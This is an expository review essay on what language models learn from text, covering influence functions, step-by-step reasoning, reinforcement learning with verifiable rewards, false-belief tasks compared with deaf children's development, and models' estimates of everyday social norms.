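Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L(x, θ) is its prediction error on document x, and f is the log-probability it gives to the answer. ∇L describes how training on the document pushes the parameters, H⁻¹ converts that push into an actual change in them, and ∇f describes which changes would make the answer more likely. A document gets a high score if it moves the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more likely. For models this large, H⁻¹ also has to be approximated, but a retraining test supported the scores. Removing high-scoring documents from a smaller training set and retraining hurt accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

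Ruis and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data for influence. The answers to factual questions appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero. Gaps in the sample don't fully explain these low figures, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions the researchers found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500.

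A document that influenced how the models answered one mathematical question also tended to influence their answers to others of the same type with different numbers. This mostly didn't happen with the factual questions. The pattern was strongest when the models had to find the slope of a line through two points. Pages that gave the formula, or code that applied it, were among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that calculates the equation of a line, which shows the method for all the slope questions but doesn't contain any of their answers.

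The sample was a small part of the training data, so the models could have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for sums with small numbers. They also found that questions that only looked like the mathematical ones mostly didn't share influential documents. But they tested only three kinds of school mathematics, and some of the overlap came from how the steps were laid out.

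Models can learn useful procedures from data that isn't about any particular subject. According to *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), training models briefly on abstract, structured data improves what they later learn from language, code and mathematics.

### Why writing out the steps helps

The facts and methods needed to answer a question may all appear in text, but on different pages. An encyclopedia's article on France names the capital but usually leaves the capital's climate to the article on Paris. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) use this example in *Why think step by step?* to explain why models often answer better after writing out intermediate steps, even though the steps add no new information.

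Suppose a model has never read about anybody singing at an interview for a job in a bank. It has read that 90% of banks hold formal interviews, and that singing offends the panel at 95% of formal interviews and 30% of informal ones. If the type of interview is all that matters, it can write

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) P(B | A)

where A is the bank, B is the type of interview and C is an offended panel. The answer is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 0.89. A model that answers at once has no direct evidence connecting banks with offence, and may fall back on the average for all interviews. If half of all interviews are formal, that is about 0.63.

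Prystawski and colleagues proved that a learner who has seen only neighbouring pairs in a chain of variables makes less biased estimates by going through the intermediate steps. They then trained small language models on artificial worlds of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, keeping 25 strongly related pairs from ever appearing together in the training samples. When the samples showed clusters of closely linked variables, the models estimated the unseen relationships much better if they first wrote down values for other variables. The models could choose helpful variables without being told which to use.

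The reasoning steps helped little when each sample showed nearly all the variables at once. They also didn't make up for training on samples that grouped largely unrelated variables, because those models had never learned the individual links reliably. When the samples grouped related variables, reasoning greatly reduced the training needed. A model trained on samples that showed nearly all the variables together, including the 25 pairs, needed over three times as much training to do as well by answering directly.

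Ordinary text is far messier than these worlds, but writers tend to discuss related things together. A model can therefore work out some of what writers leave unsaid, as long as somebody has written down each connecting step.

### Common tasks and common answers

Methods learned from text may work better on the cases people write about most. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models trained to predict the next word would do better on common tasks and on tasks with likely answers, even when likelihood doesn't affect which answer is correct.

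One of their tests was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12, but no harder to decode. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something that wasn't exactly planned from the beginning, but with a shift of 12 it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

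The answer's likelihood also affected accuracy. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, and 53% of the time when it wasn't. People also find the alphabet harder to recite backwards, so doing better at a familiar task doesn't prove that someone lacks a general method. But a person who can decode one shift cipher can decode another by counting letters, and won't produce a fluent but wrong sentence instead.

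A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, which reinforcement learning had trained to reason before answering. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on rare versions of a task as on common ones. But it did worse on the rare versions when the tasks were harder, for example when it had to sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

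These results are old and don't show how large the effect is in 2026 models. Because o1 already scored close to full marks on several of the easier tasks, detecting any difference in its successors would probably require harder tasks.

### Logic and believable conclusions

The argument "anything with an engine needs oil, and cars need oil, so cars have engines" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises, because something without an engine might need oil too. People often accept such arguments because they believe the conclusion, and reject valid arguments whose conclusions they find absurd. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared language models with people on three kinds of logical problem and found the same tendency in both.

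Newer models vary widely in belief bias. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 short arguments. They measured belief bias as accuracy when logic and belief agree, minus accuracy when they conflict. Twelve models showed some bias, and the average gap was 10.8 percentage points. The best models had gaps below 2 points, and the worst had a gap of 46.9.

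The largest gaps may have little to do with belief. Half of the arguments used invented words like "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues counted the conclusions of these arguments as unbelievable. They therefore treated logic and belief as agreeing when such an argument was invalid and conflicting when it was valid. By their totals, a program that labeled every argument invalid would get 64 of the 82 agreeing cases right but only 20 of the 78 conflicting ones. Its "belief bias" would be 52 percentage points, even though it has no beliefs and ignores the content of the arguments. The small gaps are easier to trust, since some of the models judged validity perfectly, which leaves no room for bias.

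Developers can also train the fault away. At a 2026 competition on separating logic from content, the system that Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) describe in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* judged every English argument correctly, with no measurable effect of content. Its training used artificial examples and penalised answers that followed plausibility. It scored 89% on arguments in several languages with irrelevant premises added. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), small models translate each argument into formal logic and a separate program checks the proof. Content affected the results less than when the same models judged the arguments directly. So a believable conclusion could still bias small models in 2026, but models don't inevitably acquire the fault by learning from people who share it.

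### What finished solutions leave out

Writers tend to leave out their failed attempts, so a model trained on finished solutions gets many examples of correct steps and relatively few of someone catching a mistake and backtracking.

Training with verifiable rewards lets a model learn from its own failures. The model writes several attempts at a problem, often eight, and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely, and the cycle repeats. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes this process in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The rewards depended only on the final answer and the format, so nobody told the model how to reason, but it still learned to check its own work and reconsider its approach.

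Text does contain some backtracking. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that earlier studies found both backtracking and self-checking in base models. Their own experiment shows how little of the writing has to change for accuracy to improve. They gave 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, to a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and to a version of it trained with verifiable rewards. The trained version wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, and its accuracy was 19.3% instead of 10.0%.

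The researchers then let the base model write the solutions but replaced its next token with the trained model's whenever their first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4%, nine tenths of the way to the trained model's score. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, was enough to raise it to 13.2%. A few tokens can have such a large effect because everything that follows depends on them.

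Inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the later replacements. The benefit seems to depend on turning back at the right moment, and adding a phrase doesn't give a model the judgment to do that. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o seldom really changed their plan partway through a solution, and that their accuracy was typically lower when they did. This doesn't show that changing plans is harmful, since a model has more reason to change plans when its solution is going badly.

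Verifiable rewards may also affect whether a model uses the steps it writes. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced models' written steps with random ones to see how the final answers changed. On addition, GPT-4's accuracy only fell from 99.8% to 99.4%, so its answers barely depended on the steps. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 99.6% to 27.8%. The researchers conclude that training with verifiable rewards makes answers depend more on the reasoning, whereas training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning doesn't. The comparison between these two models is less clear-cut, because GPT-4 depended more on its steps than DeepSeek-R1 did on multiplication, and the models differ in much besides their training.

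### Does the training add anything new?

Researchers disagree about whether verifiable rewards teach models to reason in new ways or only make them use what they learned in pretraining more reliably. Much of the argument is about a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

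A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Its average pass@1 across the two problems rises from 5% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. The trained model is more useful to someone who wants one answer, even though it can solve fewer problems.

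Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models were ahead when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The researchers read the base model's rare successes on 25 hard questions and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the questions. They concluded that the training draws out reasoning the base model already has. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one expanded the range of problems it could solve.

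In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@256 tends to fall but argue that the average hides real gains. If one of eight training attempts succeeds, a reasonable estimate of p is 1/8, which puts pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise the measure, but it makes the model's attempts more alike and may make it lose solutions to other problems. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

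They also found that ordinary training enabled the model to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. But the base model may already have been able to solve some of these occasionally, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

In a more striking case, from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a small Qwen model initially solved none of the problems in a family of artificial puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. Other tests found limits. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning improved separate mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning could extend a model's ability from chains of two sub-problems to chains of three to five,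 but only if the model had already seen some examples of chaining.

A controlled experiment helps reconcile these findings. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Further training with rewards never improved pass@128 on problems of that length. But when this training used problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, pass@128 rose on those and on problems with 15 to 20.

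They also tested whether the models could apply skills learned in one setting, such as a zoo, to another, such as a school. Reinforcement learning couldn't teach this when the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but it could at 1%, even though all the pretraining examples from that setting were of the simplest kind. It seems that a model has to learn the parts of a solution from text, and rewards can then teach it to combine them into longer solutions than any it has read.

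I think the dispute is partly about what counts as new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even a program that picks tokens at random would eventually write any proof, given enough attempts. A base model that finds a solution once in a million attempts can technically solve the problem, but that is of little use to anyone. Training that makes the solution reliable has added something, even if every step was already possible.

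### Open problems and everyday research

The experiments behind this dispute mostly used small models and problems with known answers, but the leading models of 2026 have gone well beyond both. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for one of them, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and states that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. No text contained the solution to an open problem, so the model can't have recalled it. This rules out the view that a system trained largely on human writing can only repeat what people have worked out. It doesn't show how much pretraining and reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used together, each contributed.

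The same generation of models that can help to solve an open problem does less well at ordinary research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested recent models on tasks from its own work. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

One explanation is that a program can check a proof but can't check whether a researcher has emphasised the right finding, so models have had far more practice at work that earns an automatic reward. Another is that text teaches this skill badly, because experienced researchers can't fully explain how they recognise an important result and their papers show only what they chose. Both may be true. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, advises developers to make tasks checkable wherever they can, but accepts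 that they mostly can't do this for open-ended helpfulness. Human values have no comparable check either.

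## Other people's beliefs and intentions

To predict what people will do, we often need to know what they believe, even when they are wrong. A candidate who hasn't heard that her interview has moved to another building will go to the old one. Novels, gossip and court reports are full of people acting on mistakes like this, and the writer often explains what the person was thinking. Text might therefore teach a learner a lot about beliefs.

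Psychologists test this kind of reasoning with the false-belief task. In an example from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Sean puts a book in a box and leaves the room. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. When Sean comes back and wants to read, he will look in the box because he doesn't know the book has moved, but someone who keeps track only of the book will say he will look in the basket. In the true-belief version, Sean watches Anna move the book, so he will look in the basket. Most children get such stories right from the age of four or five, while most three-year-olds name the object's real location.

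### Deaf children who learn to sign late

Even if adults can think about other people's beliefs without language, children may need language to learn how. Researchers can test this by studying deaf children, many of whom learn to sign only when they start school because over 90% have hearing parents, most of whom sign poorly or not at all.

Peterson and Siegal's *Insights into Theory of Mind from Deafness and Autism* (2000) reviews 11 studies of deaf children. In one study, only 35% of 26 signers aged 8 to 13 from hearing homes passed the task. In another, 46% of signers from hearing homes passed, compared with 89% of native signers, who had grown up with a fluent signer in the family. Both groups were deaf, so deafness alone can't explain the gap, though the study included only about nine native signers.

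The late signers had particular difficulty reasoning about minds. They were worse at saying what an absent person would still believe than at a comparable task in which an experimenter photographs a scene, changes it and asks what the photograph shows. The difficulty was not just a misunderstanding of the questions, because *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports similar delays on tasks designed to use as few words as possible.

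Peterson and Siegal think these children had missed out on conversation. In one study they cite, 81% of hearing mothers said they could communicate with their deaf preschoolers only about things that were present. That leaves out other people's beliefs, because a mother can't point at a belief the way she can point at a cup.

This evidence is correlational, and the signing families may have differed from the rest in other ways. The pattern doesn't always appear, either. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study of deaf young adults in which the age of learning to sign didn't predict how well they did on harder tasks, such as understanding a double bluff. And according to *False belief understanding in deaf children*, studies of where babies look suggest that children under two may expect people to act on false beliefs. Researchers dispute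 what those studies show, but if babies do expect this, language must build on an ability they already have.

### Adults without a full language

Children's delays might only mean that they need more time. Researchers could test this with adults in Nicaragua. Around 1980, deaf pupils at a centre for special education in Managua began to create their own sign language. Its early form had few signs for mental states such as knowing and thinking, and later pupils developed a richer form.

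For *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Pyers and Senghas followed users of Nicaraguan Sign Language for two years. In their test, as Scientific American describes it, participants saw pictures in which two boys put a toy under a bed, one leaves, and the other moves it. They then chose between two endings, in which the returning boy looks either under the bed or in the new place. Adults who had learned the early form of the language as children didn't show an understanding of false belief, despite years of living among other people. Those whose language developed during the study also got better at the task.

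The study followed the same people over time, so lasting differences between individuals can't explain the improvement. Pyers and Senghas conclude that learning language caused it. That is plausible, but people who were learning new signs may also have been spending more time with other signers, and the study can't fully separate the effects of the two.

Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never learned a shared language and used their own gestures with their families. Each participant chose a plate of four cookies as the best of three plates, then tried a cookie and found that all four were fake. The participant was then paid to predict which plate a newcomer would choose. All four participants predicted the plate with two real cookies, as if the newcomer already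 knew about the fakes. Yet they had no trouble identifying what a person sitting opposite them could see.

Language didn't guarantee success, though, since only four of eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling passed the same test. The groups are also too small to rule out chance. If background made no difference and four of these twelve people passed, all four gesture users would fail about 14% of the time.

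Training studies test cause and effect more directly, because the researchers decide what language the children get. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) cites two, by Hale and Tager-Flusberg (2003) and Gola (2012), as support for the idea that exposure to language improves reasoning about minds. The first concerned sentences like "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies", which can be true even if Fred stayed at home, and the second concerned verbs for mental states. Such studies can show that a particular kind of language helps, but not that language would be enough without everything else a child experiences. Children also learn language by talking with people who respond to them, while a text-only learner just reads.

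### Language models as a baseline

Nobody can raise a child on text alone, but training a language model comes close to that experiment. Engineers don't build any notion of people or beliefs into the model. If a model trained only on text can predict where Sean will look, then patterns in text are enough, in principle, to produce that behaviour.

In 2022, Trott and colleagues wrote 12 new stories, so that no model could have read them before, and made 16 versions of each, 192 passages in all. The versions varied whether the character saw the object move, which location came first, which came last, and whether the final sentence was of the form "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". Each passage mentioned both locations twice, so counting words wouldn't give the answer. The researchers then compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the two possible endings:

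log odds = log P(start) − log P(end)

Here "start" is the object's first location and "end" is its last, which in Sean's case are the box and the basket. A positive score means that the model assigns a higher probability to "box" than to "basket". The score should be positive if Sean was away when the book moved and negative if he watched.

GPT-3 rated the right word as more likely 74.5% of the time, while 613 people who each completed one passage scored 82.7%. But that version of GPT-3 had also been trained to follow instructions. When models had to write the next word themselves, it scored 73.4% and the largest base model, which lacked that training, scored 60.4%, so text alone may not explain the result.

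Trott and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with 41 open models from five families. In 14 of them (34%), the odds shifted reliably in the right direction depending on whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, again reached 74.5%. They included the base model, so this result is better evidence than GPT-3's that pretraining can teach some sensitivity to beliefs.

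The researchers also tested whether any model could fully account for people's answers. They first predicted each person's answer from the model's log odds and features of the wording, then added whether the character had seen the object move. This extra fact shouldn't have improved the prediction if the log odds already captured everything people took from the story, but it improved the prediction for all 41 models. The best model's log odds explained only 26% of the variation in people's answers from one passage to another.

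The human score of 82.7% depends on whom we count. The researchers recruited 1,156 people and excluded nearly half, mostly for wrong answers to simple questions about where the object was at the start and the end. Among all recruits who named one of the two locations, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. Many of the excluded people gave answers unrelated to the story, so leaving them out makes sense. But the exclusions probably also removed some people who had read the story and found it hard to follow.

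### Why "thinks" suggests a mistake

The choice of verb in a passage did affect models much as it affected people. If a colleague says "John thinks the interview is at ten", you may suspect that it isn't. Likewise, people completing the passages were more likely to choose the object's old location after "thinks" than after a phrase like "looks for". Trott and colleagues found the same tendency in most models, and the size of the effect in people was at the 49th percentile of the sizes found in models.

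Writers often use "thinks" when a claim is doubtful or false, since they could have written "knows" if they were sure of it. A model can learn this association from many sentences. To work out where Sean will look, a model has to keep track of who was in the room and update each person's beliefs separately. Trott and colleagues suggest that this is harder to learn from word statistics, which would explain why models matched people on the effect of "thinks" but not on the other effect. The match shows that people could learn the association from text, but they may have learned it some other way.

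### What the baseline can't show

The models may have fallen short of people more because of their own limits than because of the limits of text. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and the study left out the leading closed models. Size alone may not close the gap, since seven larger open models, most with 70 billion parameters or more, scored between 57.8% and 73.4%. But all the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

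Language models' successes don't show that a child could learn about beliefs from language alone, because a child hears far fewer words. Trott and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 was trained on over 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Answering correctly about Sean requires knowing where the book is and where Sean thinks it is. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) looked for both pieces of information in two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. It used probes on the models' attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the text, to try to detect whether a statement was true from the protagonist's point of view and whether it was true from that of an "oracle" who knows everything that happened in the story.

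Simple probes could recover both kinds of belief, though accuracy varied with the model and task, and the activations contained more information about the oracle's view than the protagonist's. This resembles the error three-year-olds make when they answer with what they themselves know to be true. A more powerful probe did better, but it may have computed some of the beliefs itself instead of reading them from the activations. Neither probe shows whether the models use these representations when they answer.

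*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota et al., 2026) instead asked models to state what every character in a story believes. If Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket after Bob leaves, a model might correctly say that Bob will look in the box, but wrongly say that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. A test that asks only where Bob will look would miss the second error. *OmniToM* scored the models' lists of beliefs for correctness and completeness, and the best score was 61.63%. Models had particular trouble working out which facts each character knew.

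The score is hard to interpret because people annotated only 21 stories, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference answers for the other 895. A model could therefore lose marks for listing different beliefs than Claude did, even if it made no mistakes about the story.

### Small changes to the story

If the box were made of glass, Sean would see that it was empty when he came back. A person would notice that this changes the answer, but a model that has learned the usual plot might still predict that he will look in the box. In 2023 Tomer Ullman reported that models of the time failed after small changes to such stories, which suggested that they had learned the form of the test and not how beliefs work.

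A model that fails in this way may not understand beliefs, or it may have missed that people can see through glass. Ullman also argued that a test can be valid for people without being valid for models, because we judge intelligence partly by the process behind an answer. In 2025, Hu, Sosa and Ullman revisited how to evaluate models, and researchers still disagree about what the false-belief task measures in them.

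Trott and colleagues recommend a method from research on animals. A chimpanzee that reacts to another animal's closed eyes may have learned a rule about eyes. If it reacts the same way to a turned head and to a solid barrier, that is stronger evidence that it understands the other animal can't see. Researchers could test models on a similarly wide range of situations in which a character misses something. No behavioural test could satisfy someone who holds that a system without a body or a social life can't understand beliefs whatever it does.

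### From answering to acting

A model may be able to say what someone believes and still fail to act on that knowledge, and the same gap may exist for moral knowledge. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a version of the false-belief task in which a model had to cause a character's mistake, rather than read about it, by moving people and objects between rooms. To make Sean believe that the book is in the box when it isn't, for example, the model has to let him see it there, send him out and then move it. In a matching test, the model only answered questions about a story in which these events had already happened.

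On tasks involving false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it answered questions. A reduction that large would lower a success rate of 80% to 33%. GPT-5 showed no clear gap between acting and answering questions, though it may have a small one that the researchers couldn't confirm because they used a strict statistical threshold. It succeeded on about 80% of the 600 acting tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 human participants, who did the tasks by dragging objects on a screen.

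GPT-5 was also less consistent than people when the setting of a task changed, for example from a hospital to a wedding reception. The change did not affect the solution, so this inconsistency is a newer and milder form of the brittleness that Ullman found.

All the models were better at making someone believe something true than something false. Slater and colleagues call this a good sign for alignment, but they also explain that creating a false belief is harder because it requires hiding information. People showed the same difference. It is probably a difference in skill, and it is weak evidence that a model would be unwilling to deceive.

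Competitive games test whether a player can use beliefs about an opponent's intentions. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues had models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while a computer opponent chooses whether to inspect. The employee gains by predicting the inspections, but the opponent adapts to the employee's choices. GPT-5 did about as well as people. Most of the older models did much worse, though they improved when the researchers told them to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own.

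| Model | Average payoff | Payoff when told to predict first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |

Two of the three models improved greatly while predicting their opponent no better than a coin flip would, so the improvement doesn't show that they already knew what the opponent would do and only needed a reminder to use that knowledge. The instruction may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive, since groups of players that switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more.

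Sohail and colleagues had GPT-5 play rock-paper-scissors with meaningless letters for the moves, so that it couldn't fall back on habits learned from text. It played three kinds of opponent, the most sophisticated of which allowed for the player trying to predict it. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to each opponent and did better than people. Repetitiveness is less likely to explain these results.

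## Social norms and moral concepts

A job candidate may know what her interviewers believe and want, and still not know whether she can drink the glass of water on the table. That depends on a norm, and writers seldom state norms that their readers already follow. They write far more about cruelty, cheating and betrayal. Researchers have mostly tested models on everyday norms by comparing their answers with people's, while research on moral concepts has mainly examined how models represent them internally.

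### Closer to the average than any participant

In the survey by Strimling and colleagues, 555 Americans each rated 50 of 555 pairs, each combining a behaviour with a situation. Four models estimated the average rating for every pair. Their estimates accounted for 82% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 91% (GPT-5) of the variation in the averages. The researchers also measured how far each model and each participant was from the average on a typical pair. Participants could give only whole numbers, so the last column shows the same comparison after rounding the models' estimates.

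| Model | Average error, in points out of 9 | Participants with a larger error | The same, with rounded estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The comparison favours the models, because the researchers asked them for the average but asked people for their own ratings. If half of Americans rated drinking water at an interview as a 3 and the other half as an 8, the average would be 5.5. Everyone would be 2.5 points away from it, even people who knew that opinion was divided, while a model that answered 5.5 would make no error.

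Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate how appropriate a behaviour is, they are reporting what they see as a shared standard more than their personal taste. That is plausible for singing at an interview, but less convincing for praying aloud on a bus, where someone may know the prevailing view and disagree with it. In *LLM knowledge of social norms*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) thinks the test is biased in people's favour because their answers define the right one. But the right answer is the average of their answers, so an individual with an unusual opinion gets no credit for knowing what others think. Häggström also warns against assuming that a model that knows norms is inclined to follow them, which the survey didn't test.

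The same four researchers later removed the mismatch between the tasks in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026) by asking 320 people to estimate the averages too. The six models still clearly outperformed the average person, so their advantage isn't just a product of how the first study put the question. Many people gave extreme answers, as if each behaviour were simply right or wrong, even though they were asked what the population thinks.

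One explanation is that a model is trained on far more opinions than anyone could hear in a lifetime. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* cites a description of language models as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing", because so many people contributed to their training data. A person may have attended a dozen interviews and heard about a few dozen more, so her view on drinking the water at an interview will depend heavily on which ones they were.

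### Mistakes that models share

Americans on average rated the appropriateness of reading in church at 6.4 out of 9, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. Claude's and Gemini's estimates were also too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants thought of hymns and prayers, while the models treated it as reading a book of one's own. All four models estimated between 1 and 2 for mumbling at the movies, which people rated at 4, perhaps because mumbling is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. All four also overestimated the rating for kissing at the movies by 1.5 to 3 points, which may be because fiction often shows it but rarely mentions the people sitting nearby.

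The researchers chose these examples from GPT-4.5's ten worst errors, some of which only GPT-4.5 made. It rated waving to a friend in one's own room almost five points too low, while the other three models were off by about one point or less. GPT-5 erred in the opposite direction on the church example, by 1.6 points.

The correlations between models' errors across all 555 pairs are better evidence that the models share weaknesses. These ranged from 0.29, for GPT-5 and Claude, to 0.60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini. Some correlation would arise even if the models shared no weaknesses, because each human average comes from a limited number of ratings, and a chance error in that average affects every model's measured error. But the averages' typical standard error of 0.32 is small compared with the models' errors and would produce a correlation of only about 0.1.

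Strimling and colleagues suggest that these errors may mark a limit on what any system can learn from patterns in text. The error about reading in church may instead come from misinterpreting the question. The models have certainly read that congregations use hymn books, but a three-word phrase doesn't show which kind of reading the survey meant. A longer description might remove the error. The kissing error is harder to explain this way.

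Shared errors matter to anyone who hopes to improve estimates by asking several models. If n estimates have errors with the same variance σ², and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has the variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The six correlations between the four models average about 0.49. By this formula, averaging the four would reduce the typical error by about a fifth, and adding more similar models could never reduce it by more than about 30%. Averaging four people whose errors were unrelated would halve the typical error, and averaging a hundred would reduce it by 90%.

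The follow-up found that combining models' estimates helped little, while combining people's estimates helped dramatically, even though individual people did much worse than individual models. A mixture of people and models did better than either group alone, so the people's estimates must have contained something that the models' lacked. This may have been experience of sitting in cinemas and churches, or it may have been a shared understanding of the survey's wording, since the people who estimated the average ratings would have thought of hymn books for the same reason as the people who supplied the ratings.

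Neither study shows that the models learned these norms from text alone, since post-training may have contributed. The norms were also American. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) found that models make the norms of 90 societies look much more alike than they are.

### Who enforces a norm, and how

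Someone can know that people disapprove of something without knowing what they will do about it. If a man takes credit for a colleague's work, his sister may tell him off, another colleague may complain about him over lunch, and a stranger who overhears the story will probably do nothing. Social scientists use the term metanorms for the shared expectations about who responds to a broken norm and how.

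To test models on metanorms, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, took 450 situations from a collection based partly on Reddit posts and asked 871 people how different observers would feel and react. The expected reactions depended strongly on how close the observer was to the person who broke the norm:

| Observer | Does nothing | Confronts the person |
|---|---|---|
| Family member or close friend | 22% | 35% |
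| Coworker, acquaintance or distant friend | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

People expected strangers to disapprove the most but do the least about it, presumably because a stranger has little standing to interfere. Anger, contempt and disgust made up 65% of the emotions that people expected in strangers, compared with 47% of those they expected in close friends and relatives.

The six models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, overpredicted punishment, specifically gossip and verbal confrontation. The three open models overpredicted gossip among coworkers and acquaintances by as much as 66%. When the question changed from what observers would do to what they should do, the models' answers shifted from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The commercial models correctly predicted that strangers mostly do nothing, so they had learned part of the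 pattern.

The models also rarely attributed shame or guilt to observers. People expected these feelings fairly often in close friends and relatives (19% of emotions), such as a woman's shame at her brother's behaviour. Rai and colleagues note that these feelings can lead someone to apologise to the injured party or talk privately with the offender. A model that leaves them out will predict condemnation in cases where a family might try to put things right.

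Reporting bias could produce this pattern. People may post about a row with a cousin over borrowed money, but they have little reason to post about noticing a stranger's bad manners and walking on. Rai and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and post-training could also have made the models more likely to recommend action. Their human data is also limited because it records what people expect observers to do rather than what observers actually did. Agreement between raters was only moderate, so the averages over many situations are more reliable than the answer for any one of them.

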